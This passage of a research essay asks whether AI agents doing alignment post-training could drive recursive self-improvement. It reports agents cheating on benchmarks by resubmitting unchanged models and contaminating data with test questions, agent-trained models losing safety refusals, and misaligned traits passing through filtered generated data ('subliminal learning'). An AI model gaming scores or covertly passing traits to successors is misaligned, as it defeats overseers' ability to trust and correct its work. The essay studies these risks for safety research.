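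The agent did change strategy when a person told it to. Lim and colleagues branched runs at a midpoint, gave one branch a single instruction to switch strategies, and let the other continue with the same remaining budget. The branch that switched did better on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. Human review before training was less useful, because it changed which strategy the agent settled on, but the agent still stuck with that strategy.

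From this they conclude that agents fail to decide to reconsider a strategy, and that there is little room to improve execution. The first conclusion seems right, but the second is hard to reconcile with their own results. On HumanEval, the extra help raised the score by about 31 points, from 32.0% to 62.8%, while the agent kept trying variants of supervised fine-tuning without changing strategy. The 17.44 points are also the largest of three results and include the effect of whatever the person knew about when to switch.

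The agents in the ten-failure study did change methods on two of the failures, perhaps because they lost only half an hour on a wrong guess. A PostTrainBench agent completes about four training runs in its ten hours, so it risks about a quarter of its time when it tries a new method.

A statistical model can choose the next training recipe instead of the agent, as in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). A language model first lists options for each part of the recipe: data sources, data processing, the mix of subjects, and the training method. For each trial it then proposes several combinations, and the statistical model, fitted to all earlier results, picks the most promising one. The system therefore passes over an unpromising plan even if the language model would have stayed with it. On six of the PostTrainBench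 tests at once, it scored 41.1 with Qwen3-1.7B, against 15.4 for the strongest rival method, and 53.8 with Qwen3-4B, against 40.8. These scores aren't comparable with those on the main leaderboard, because a single model has to do well on all six tests and the averaging is different.

Part of that gain may come from fewer failed runs, since Liu and colleagues also supply a fixed workflow for training and evaluation. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoTrainess* that ready-made procedures for data, training, evaluation and planning raised GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench from 23.2% to 26.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1% to 19.6%. Those procedures contain what human engineers have learned, so only part of the improvement is the agent's own.

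A developer's successor will usually have had some post-training before an agent starts on it, and such a model is easier to damage. In *ImproveAnyTask*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on both base models and models that had already been post-trained. Their system makes the agent name one main weakness, compare several published remedies, and try the chosen one on a small sample before the full run. Across 11 tasks, it raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model by 18.3 points and that of the post-trained version by 12.0. Without the system, agents could easily make the post-trained version worse. Codex, for example, lowered that model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 58.7% to 53.4%.

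All the agents in that comparison could use a stronger teacher model. A frontier developer has no such teacher, so the gains may not be as large for its successor model.

### Ten agents build general assistants

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, set a task much closer to a developer's. From September 29, 2026, ten frontier models had six days to turn the same NVIDIA base model into the best assistant they could. The base model has about 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. Each agent could use 1,000 GPU-hours and spend $300 on its own model calls. No person chose any of the data or wrote any of the training code. The only information the agents had about the evaluation was that it would use hidden tests and the judgments of human users.

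Visitors to a conference and a website asked questions, saw two anonymous answers side by side and voted. Huang and colleagues turned the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model and adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. A model rated 100 points higher than another should win 64% of the votes between them. They also measured how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own finished version each agent closed, taking the median over 12 benchmarks.

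| Agent that trained the model | GPU-hours used | Benchmark gap closed | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | 1,038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | 42% | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | 52% | 1,024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | 1,002 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | 35% | 982 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | 32% | 934 |
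| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 |
| NVIDIA's own version | | 100% | 1,094 |

The model that GPT-6 Astra trained matched NVIDIA's with the adjustment for style, which is a much stronger result than any in the original PostTrainBench paper. Without the adjustment, NVIDIA's model leads by 1,182 to 1,161. It also leads on most benchmarks. NVIDIA's model answered with its reasoning mode turned off.

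All ten agents used conventional recipes, fine-tuning on public instruction data, and six then added preference optimization. They spent much of their time on memory errors, full disks and queues. Using more of the GPU budget did not lead to a better model, and the agents' judgment of their own work seems to have mattered more. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours because its model had correctly answered 59 of 60 questions on a test Gemini had written itself. Muse Spark 1.3 trained its model on long chains of reasoning. That model scored 66.7% on a mathematics competition, compared with 21.7% for NVIDIA's, but users ranked it eighth of the ten. It sometimes used up its whole allowance on hidden reasoning before it reached an answer.

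On October 10 the agents received the votes on their own models and three more days to improve them. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's version in the adjusted ratings. DeepSeek's model went from 207 points behind to 35 behind, which raises its expected share of votes against NVIDIA's from 23% to 45%. Its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Benchmark scores barely moved, with a median gain of 2 points of the gap, and agents whose models gained with users were no more likely to gain on benchmarks. The agents seem to have learned from the votes mostly what people like to read.

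None of the models trained in RSI Arena took over the research, although RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. The same ten agents worked in both stages, so the experiment tests the skill that one round of self-improvement would require. It doesn't test whether a round makes the next agent better.

The instructions also didn't mention safety, and some models became less safe. On StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, the base model scored 16.9, while the models trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse Spark scored 43.6, 34.4 and 31.4. These three refused 54 to 64% of the harmful requests, compared with 99% for NVIDIA's version. In the second stage, the StrongREJECT score of MiniMax's model rose from 2.6 to 24.5, and the model also lost 18 points of benchmark progress. A developer that lets agents work on its successor's abilities would therefore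 have to include safety in both the instructions and the score, because agents won't preserve it unprompted just by being generally skilled.

### From better behaviour to better research

Whether alignment training also makes the successor a better researcher depends on how much research it now loses through bad behaviour, of which cheating is the clearest case. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. If the agents had never cheated, they would have gained only about 2.4% more useful attempts. But that study had strict checks before training, and agents with more freedom may lose more attempts this way.

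PostTrainBench gives some reason to think that bad behaviour can make a more capable model a less useful researcher, because an agent caught cheating there forfeits a whole ten-hour run. Lim and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 for their experiments over the newer Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, which in preliminary runs either gave erratic results or contaminated their training data, for example with test questions. This is the nearest thing to evidence that bad behaviour has this effect, but it doesn't separate contamination from erratic results, which may not be misbehaviour at all.

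An agent that reported its work honestly and clearly would mainly save people's time. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact in which agents worked on alignment tasks. A run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes written in dense jargon, and researchers who read the logs often misunderstood what had happened. Some agents cheated when told to raise a score, and others raised it in ways that missed the point of the task. An agent that avoided these problems would let a research group get more done with less checking, even if its ideas were no better.

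Instruction-following affects the agent's own results more directly. In RSI Arena, the model that Step 5 Preview trained left out a required final line in 1,504 of 1,584 answers to science questions and scored 2.3%, regardless of what it knew about science. A research agent has to meet requirements like this each time it starts a job or calls a tool. When Yu and colleagues removed their written evaluation procedure, failed evaluation commands rose from 7.6% to 22.8% and the score on Qwen3-4B fell from 32.6% to 24.0%. Such procedures help only an agent that follows them. Frontier models already follow most instructions, so it is less clear how much they can still gain from better instruction-following.

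Lim and colleagues' experiments suggest that resistance to pressure and honesty about uncertainty would not fix the main problem with how an agent weighs its evidence. Their agent correctly recorded that its method had stopped working, but carried on anyway. It also turned down 21 suggestions to change course, so it yielded too little. Training against sycophancy might reinforce that habit unless the model learns to tell a good reason from mere insistence. The pairs of true and false statements in the deception method teach something like this distinction, but only for simple facts.

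### What the ten fixes cost

Researchers call a loss of general ability from safety training the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is a score on general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the pretrained model and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the model after safety training. A model that falls from 60 to 55 has paid a tax of 5. But the pretrained model is an awkward starting point. In PostTrainBench the official versions score 51.1% and the bare base models 7.5%, so ordinary post-training, which includes safety training, has a tax of about −44. Most of that has nothing to do with alignment. To isolate the effect of an alignment method, we need a model that can already answer questions, with and without the method.

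The ten-failure study comes close to this because its target models had already been through their developers' post-training. Chen and colleagues tested each model before and after the fix on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts that check whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a required format. Knowledge scores held steady or rose after the fixes for eight of the ten failures, and mathematics scores did so for seven. Mathematics scores fell most after the reward-hacking fix, by 10 points, and the social-bias fix, by 5.

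Instruction-following fell on all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points on prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic's summary of the study, says the fixes work "without degrading capabilities". The paper's claim that the methods largely preserve capability fits these results better.

Each of these falls is within the margin of error, which is how the methods passed the capability gate, but together they more likely reflect a real loss than chance. If the fixes had no effect on instruction-following, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the ten runs share five target models and the same 200 prompts, so one lucky starting score could make several fixes look harmful. If only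 the five models count as independent, the chance is about 3%.

The deception fix trained Gemma to disregard misleading text, which can also teach it to disregard harmless formatting requests. The agent had included examples to prevent this, and before training it predicted that the fix would work "without a capability tax". Deception was still among the five failures whose fixes were followed by the largest drops in instruction-following.

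This weakens the case that alignment training produces better researchers, because instruction-following was supposed to be one of the main ways it helped. The loss may not be inevitable. The agents trained small models for half an hour and had no incentive to protect general ability beyond what the gate required. They might well do better if instruction-following counted towards the score, as it does for Yao and colleagues, whose agents try to improve performance on a set of tasks that includes two tests of it. The wider literature doesn't show that an alignment tax is unavoidable either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that studies of the tax measure different things, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general abilities from adding alignment-related documents to pretraining, an earlier stage than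 the one the agents work on.

### The measurement that is missing

No study seems to have measured a successor's ability to do research before and after automated alignment training, so it is not known whether the training improves or weakens that ability. Chen and colleagues did not test coding, tool use or long tasks, and their small target models would make poor research agents anyway. The early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Sonnet 5 trained could have done research, but they report only its alignment scores and no capability results.

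A developer could test this inexpensively by training one checkpoint with and without the agents' alignment data, then having both versions work as agents on PostTrainBench. Rank and colleagues put the cost of running all 28 tasks at $600 to $750 in model use for Opus 4.6, plus up to about $840 for GPUs, so three passes with each version would cost less than $10,000. Opus 4.6's overall score varied between passes with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so this comparison could detect a difference of roughly 3 to 4 points. The agent's gain over the bare base models was 15.7 points. The experiment would therefore reveal a large benefit or loss, but detecting a 10% change in that gain, about 1.6 points, would take many more passes.

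Kimi K3's weights are public, so an outside group with enough hardware to post-train it could try this without a developer's help. The group could also have both versions repeat part of the ten-failure study, which would test the kind of research the loop depends on.

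## Whether the gains compound from one model to the next

The case for treating automated prosaic alignment as a route to recursive self-improvement rests on five premises:

1. Agents can improve the post-training that makes models better behaved.
2. Developers use these improvements to train successors, which then take over the research.
3. The improvements make each successor a better researcher than it would otherwise have been.
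4. Each round adds at least as much research ability as the round before.
5. The rest of AI research does not hold the loop back.

If all five are true, research ability should keep rising even when developers stop adding staff and computing power.

There is good evidence that agents can do this research, at least on failures that sound benchmarks already measure, but Anthropic has not said that it trained a released model with a method its agents chose. Nobody has measured whether such work makes the successor a better researcher. It might not, because a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

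People also disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. In a July note, two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that some writers use the term whenever models help produce better models. Others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for growth without human help. Constitutional AI would have met the loosest definition in 2022. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which fits the premises above. It requires a system to help produce a successor that can make a similar further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this has to continue along a sequence of systems.

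### How gains add up over several rounds

Let $g_1$ be the gain in research ability from the first round, as a percentage of the first agent's ability, and let $\rho$ be the feedback ratio. If the ratio stays the same, the total gain after $N$ rounds is

$$g_1\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^{N-1}) = g_1\,\frac{1-\rho^N}{1-\rho}.$$

In a hypothetical case where the first gain is 10% and each later gain is 0.4 times the one before, the next two gains are 4% and 1.6%, and the total levels off at about 17%. If the ratio is 1.2 instead, the next two gains are 12% and 14.4%, and the total reaches 74% after five rounds and 260% after ten. Both cases look the same after one round, so even a very large first gain wouldn't tell us whether later gains will shrink or grow. Measuring the ratio takes at least two rounds, and no experiment with research agents seems to have run that many.

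The ratio is measured per round, not per month. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, if more work gets done in a given time. If the ratio were 0.9 and each round took half as long as the last, progress would look faster every month, but the total gain could never exceed 100%.

One reason to expect a ratio below 1 is that agents may quickly use up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, which may soon run out of low branches. The ten-failure study fits this picture, since the agents made most of their progress in the first quarter of each run. A better agent can find harder improvements, so the ratio depends on whether each new model finds enough of them to make up for the easy ones already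 used. A new model's greater ability helps less if the model keeps to its first strategy, as the agents on PostTrainBench nearly always did.

### When agents speed up only part of the research

Alignment post-training is one part of AI research, and making it faster leaves the other parts as slow as before. If it accounts for a share $p$ of the work and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

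$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If alignment work took 20% of total development time (an invented figure), making it ten times faster would speed up development by a factor of 1 / (0.8 + 0.02), or about 1.22. Even infinitely fast alignment work would raise that factor only to 1.25.

This ceiling also lowers the feedback ratio. If the next model makes alignment work ten times faster again, the overall factor rises only from 1.22 to 1.247. The first round added 22 percentage points and the second adds less than 3, a ratio of about 0.12, even though the agents improved by the same factor both times.

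Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach a similar result in a more general model. They suppose that AI improves only one of two components of training, and that total compute is the sum of what each component needs. As the improved component needs less compute, it makes up a smaller share of the total, and further improvements to it matter less. They call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other component. A component can also be close to a natural limit, as with low-level code that runs at 50% efficiency and so can become at most twice as efficient.

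Agents that do only alignment post-training are clear candidates for a short spurt of progress. Even some of the alignment work is still slow and done by people. Chen and colleagues note that each model needs newly curated benchmarks, because the old tasks are too easy for more capable models. People did that curation in their study, so for now each round would begin with people building tests, however fast the agents work afterwards.

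If a developer also used the agents to improve their successor's general abilities, the gains would come from automated AI research more broadly, not just from alignment research.

### Returns to software research

Most work on whether AI progress can speed itself up concerns AI research as a whole. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. The answer depends on $r$, the number of times software doubles in effectiveness each time cumulative research effort on it doubles.

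A toy example shows when gains compound. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the two systems need three months and the four systems that follow need 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish in a month and a half and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only when the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce.

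In their full model, each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the last. With $r = 0.7$, each takes 35% longer than the one before. With $r = 1$, they all take the same time, and with $r = 3$, each takes 37% less time.

To estimate $r$, Eth and Davidson compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. Their central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. They raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because efficiency figures leave out new capabilities and much of what post-training contributes. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the data come from years when researchers had more computing power each year, which may account for some of the progress. If $r$ is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if $r$ is 2, each takes about 30% less time. Under their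 assumptions, they put the chance of an accelerating explosion at between 30% and 60%.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the gains compound, even for fully automated research. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, models the process in more detail, but both papers rely heavily on the same estimates from 2024, so their agreement adds little evidence.

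Two parts of this argument favour post-training. According to an analysis that Eth and Davidson cite, a single post-training technique can improve performance in a particular domain as much as five times more training compute would. Fine-tuning also needs few chips, so it could continue when larger experiments can't. But the feedback loop they describe only starts when AI can do all of the research. If agents do only the alignment part, doubling their number falls far short of doubling the research effort.

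Progress can still be fast when $r$ is below 1, and the loop could change AI a great deal before its gains die out. If the first doubling takes a month and $r$ is 0.7, software becomes about 30 times more effective in the first year.

### A threshold of 15% per index point

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption of full automation. In their model people, AI systems and computing power all contribute to research effort, and they ask whether progress would accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". It requires

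$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The return to research is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a model needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. The term $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the proportional rise in research effort when models become more capable, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the rise in capability when algorithms become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

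By their numbers, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of growth in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, so one more point takes roughly 1/6.5, or 15%, more efficiency. They assume that 15% more efficiency takes 15% more research effort, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. A one-point gain is therefore enough to produce the next one only if the better model raises research effort by at least 15%.

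They estimate that each point has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI gave engineers little or no help then and makes them four times as productive now, as Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey, each point multiplied their productivity by $4^{1/16}$, or about 1.09. At 15% a point, those 16 points would have made the engineers about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

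Cunningham and colleagues count progress as self-sustaining acceleration only if the growth rate rises. This is a stricter test than a feedback ratio above 1. If research ability grows by a steady 10% a round, the first three gains are 10%, 11% and 12.1% of the starting level. Each gain is 1.1 times the one before, so the feedback ratio is 1.1, but the growth rate hasn't changed.

The 15% threshold also depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. METR's note cites one estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If research inputs still triple each year, that rate lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would already exceed it. Another estimate, for pretraining at the largest scale, is 2.5-fold a year, which puts the threshold at about 18%. The note calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't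 be ruled out. The estimate is best read as weak evidence that the feedback was too small over the past two years, though it was probably getting stronger during that time.

The model suggests that gains would compound less easily in alignment post-training. The agents' methods aim to change behaviour without changing general ability, so they should add almost nothing to the capability index. To contribute, they would have to make successors better at research at the same level of capability. In the ten-failure study, ending all cheating would have given the agents about 2.4% more useful attempts. That is roughly a sixth of what one index point has to contribute, and the gain is available only once. Better instruction-following or clearer reports might add more, but those gains are also limited by the size of the losses they remove.

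### What the laboratories measure

Developers publish several signs that AI is speeding up their research, though each measures something different. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

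Lines of code are a poor measure of research because an agent can write a lot of code for a small result. The comparison of decisions is more relevant to a research loop, but it measures how good one model's choices are, not how much faster the next model arrives. Self-reports also vary. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point if they applied over the same 16 index points. An earlier METR study, from 2025, found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

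OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a chart that Simon Willison (2026) reproduced in September, the median OpenAI researcher's AI use rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in early July and roughly $600 a day by late August. Willison's best guess is that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

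Spending is an input, but in Cunningham and colleagues' model it also affects the strength of the feedback. On older estimates, one index point is worth as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of the AI researcher. If those copies take up a share $S$ of all research spending, and the developer spends efficiently, one point raises research effort by 15 to 30% of $S$. To reach the 15% threshold, the developer would have to spend half of its research budget on running AI researchers at the higher estimate, and all of it at the lower. Developers don't publish this share. OpenAI's figure of a hundredfold rise doesn't show how close the company is to the threshold, because the rise could have started from almost nothing.

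Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judges that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by much, which seems fair. None of these figures separates the effect of alignment post-training from the effects of larger training runs, better coding tools and everything else that made the newer models more useful. They are evidence about automated research in general, but provide very little evidence for or against the premise that alignment work makes better researchers.

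### Computing power and the length of training runs

Better agents can think of more experiments, but they still need chips to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and about 90% on experiments. If experiments remain essential and the supply of chips doesn't grow, more capable agents will mostly add to the number of experiments waiting to run. A study of how far researchers can make up for a lack of compute was inconclusive.

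Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Agents could also learn more from small runs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

The reply is weaker for alignment. The Bayes method that agents found on small models made no significant difference on Claude Sonnet 4, so agents have to do at least some of the search on large models, which takes much more compute. Each scored version of Qwen2.5-72B used up to 71 GPU-hours of the agents' budget, while the small models trained in half an hour. Frontier models are even larger than Qwen2.5-72B.

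The gains from better algorithms may also depend on growing compute. Research from 2025 suggests that past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model of this dependence, in which capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. If $A$ is 5 and $T$ is 10, capability is 50. Doubling $A$ to 10 raises capability to 100, but raising $A$ further has no effect unless training compute also grows.

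Alignment might help relieve the shortage by bringing in money, even if it doesn't make anyone a better researcher. A well-behaved model may sell better, and the revenue can pay for chips to train a stronger successor. But revenue and spending are only loosely linked at present, because AI developers fund most of their spending with outside investment.

Training time also limits how quickly gains can compound, because a successor can't take over the research until it has been trained, and pretraining a frontier model can occupy a large data centre for months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion more than prevent it, provided that each run is shorter than the last. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. The developer would have to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten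 the next run, which leaves less for improving the model. There may be no way to shorten the runs that leaves enough improvement to keep progress accelerating.

A loop confined to post-training avoids most of this delay. Sonnet 5's whole search took about 60 hours, so a developer could repeat a search like this many times between two pretraining runs. These short rounds can produce a much better research agent only if post-training can add enough ability.

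### Whether post-training adds abilities or draws them out

One disputed view is that pretraining gives a model nearly all of its abilities, and post-training only makes it use them. Eth and Davidson similarly write that a model typically develops its capabilities mainly in pretraining, while fine-tuning steers its behaviour or hones particular skills. They add that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 suggest a growing role for post-training.

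The mathematics of reinforcement learning seems to support the view that training draws out abilities the model already has, because an answer that the starting model would never give can't earn a reward. Researchers can test this by giving the starting model many attempts at a problem. Suppose it solves the problem in 2% of attempts and the trained model solves it in 60%. The trained model is 30 times more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the starting model has an 87% chance of finding at least one correct solution in 100 attempts, so training has made an existing ability more reliable.

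The line between drawing out an existing ability and creating a new one is less clear for long tasks. Suppose a proof takes three steps and the starting model gets each one right 10% of the time. It completes the whole proof once in a thousand attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 73% of the time. It could already do every step occasionally, but for practical purposes it now has a new ability. It can solve harder problems often enough to earn rewards on them, and the next round of training can build on those successes. Research is a long task of this kind, so greater reliability alone might let the gains compound further than the phrase "drawing out" suggests.

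PostTrainBench gives some support to both views. On most of its tests, the agents' training achieved little that a few worked examples in the prompt could not, which suggests that the training mostly drew out abilities the model already had. On function calling, only the training made a real difference.

New data is the most promising source of new abilities. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most apparent progress in algorithms has been progress in data. They think better filtering of pretraining data probably gives a one-time boost, but that developers may be able to keep producing new post-training data and to automate its production, for example by having AI systems design reinforcement learning tasks. Alignment agents could benefit from this too, although models have gained few new abilities from the simple data sources these agents have used so far.

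If the pessimistic view is right, each round draws on a fixed stock of unused ability. If every round brings out half of what is left, the feedback ratio is 0.5, and all the rounds together gain only twice as much as the first. A new pretraining run would refill the stock, but the new ability would come from the developer's chips and data rather than from the loop.

### Why alignment may fall behind capability

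Even if automated research compounds, some kinds of research may compound more than others. Chen and colleagues worry about the "naturally slowing pace of recursive self-alignment". They expect progress on alignment to continue, but perhaps more slowly than progress on capability, because researchers get feedback on capability more easily.

An agent that wants to make a model better at programming can run the model's code and see at once whether it works. Alignment failures that appear only after days of unsupervised work take much longer to observe, and they may also be rare. If, for illustration, a failure occurs in one of every hundred such runs, an agent would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To show with reasonable confidence that a fix had halved the rate, it would need more than 4,000 runs with the fix and as many without it. With the same budget,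 an agent could test thousands of changes on a short programming task.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the same pattern in research generally. AI should help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster on given hardware, and least where they are hard to check. They distinguish a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, from a broad one that extends to less well-defined work. Much of alignment is less well-defined, apart from the failures that already have good benchmarks.

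The feedback ratio could therefore be above 1 for capability and below 1 for alignment, even with the same agents working on both. Automated alignment research would still be worth having, since the gap between capability and alignment would grow faster without it. But a developer could not infer from its agents' rapid improvement that their alignment work was keeping up. It would have to measure progress in capability and alignment separately, and the alignment measurements would take longer.

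## How faults pass from one model to the next

A fault in a research agent can outlast the agent if it gets into the successor's training data. For example, an agent that gives way too easily when users object may write or select training examples that show the same tendency, and training on them can pass it to the successor. The developer's tests may miss the tendency because no user objects in them, or because the judge model shares it and rates the behaviour as polite. The successor then takes over the research, writes the next examples and perhaps judges them too. The writer, the data and the judge may then all share the tendency, so no disagreement between them would reveal it.

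A flawed benchmark can let faults persist from one model to the next even if the agents doing the research are not faulty. If a test doesn't detect some kind of failure, agents that optimise the score have no reason to fix that failure, and it can remain in every successor for as long as the developer reuses the test.

Researchers have measured parts of this path. For example, Blank and colleagues traced OLMo 3's sycophancy to the models that wrote its preference data. No one seems to have run an experiment that follows a fault through two full rounds, with a faulty successor doing the research used to train the next model.

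### Traits hidden in generated data

A model can pass a trait to another model through unrelated text, as Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the experimental design, which most later work shares. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers. A filter removes every reply that contains anything but numbers. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and trains on the numbers without seeing the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

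One explanation is that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal state in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher may reproduce those changes most easily by shifting in the same direction, which also gives it the preference.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of low-rank adapters (LoRA), which researchers often train instead of the whole model. An adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. With 10,000 examples, the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The transfer also depended on the context. One student, trained under Qwen's default system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that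 prompt but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

Feng and colleagues attribute the pattern across ranks to the learning rate, which Nief and colleagues had kept the same for every adapter. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each adapter, the smallest adapters transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also produced a strong preference for cats. Developers train on large datasets, so training all the weights doesn't rule out the effect. These figures are closer to a worst case than a typical one, because Feng and colleagues report results at the learning rate that transferred the trait most strongly.

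Penalties that keep a model close to its starting point, including a larger $\beta$ in DPO, also strengthened the transfer. Some of the agents' methods in the ten-failure study used such penalties to protect general ability, but a developer can't assume that the penalties also keep hidden traits out.

The text need not even come from the teacher. In logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues also tested, the teacher only helps to choose pairs from an existing preference dataset. For a prompt $p$ with preferred answer $r^+$ and rejected answer $r^-$, the score is

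$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)},$$

where $\pi$ is the teacher and $s$ the instruction to love owls. If the preferred answer is twice as likely as the rejected one without the instruction and three times as likely with it, $w = \log 3 - \log 2$, or 0.41. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the preference. A research agent that filters a public dataset by its own judgement might do something similar by accident, though a filter that doesn't aim at one trait would presumably pass on less of it.

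Harmful traits also spread in this way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. They had this teacher model answer harmless prompts, deleted every answer that another model judged misaligned, and trained a student on the rest. On their tests, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, the teacher 83.3% and the student 57.6%. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the student's rate was 25.6%, despite about six times as many training examples.

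In another version, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only supplied probabilities for the words in them. The rate was even higher, at 67.2%. The best sycophancy methods in the ten-failure study work in a similar way, with a frozen copy of the target model as the teacher. Checking the answers for bad content is of limited use in this setup, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities.

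Askin and colleagues also ran the process in reverse, with aligned teachers and misaligned students. The students returned almost to the original level, whereas misaligned teachers passed on only part of their behaviour. The difference may come from these models' earlier safety training, and it suggests that faults don't always spread more easily than repairs.

The need for a shared base model limits the effect further. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy. A student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5%, and a control trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers scored 9.3%. Some preferences do pass between different base models, apparently through subtle hints in the wording, and OLMo 3 picked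 up its sycophancy from Qwen.

Hidden transfer is most likely when a developer repeatedly post-trains the same base model, as it might in fast rounds between two pretraining runs. Pretraining a new base model for the successor would probably prevent much of it.

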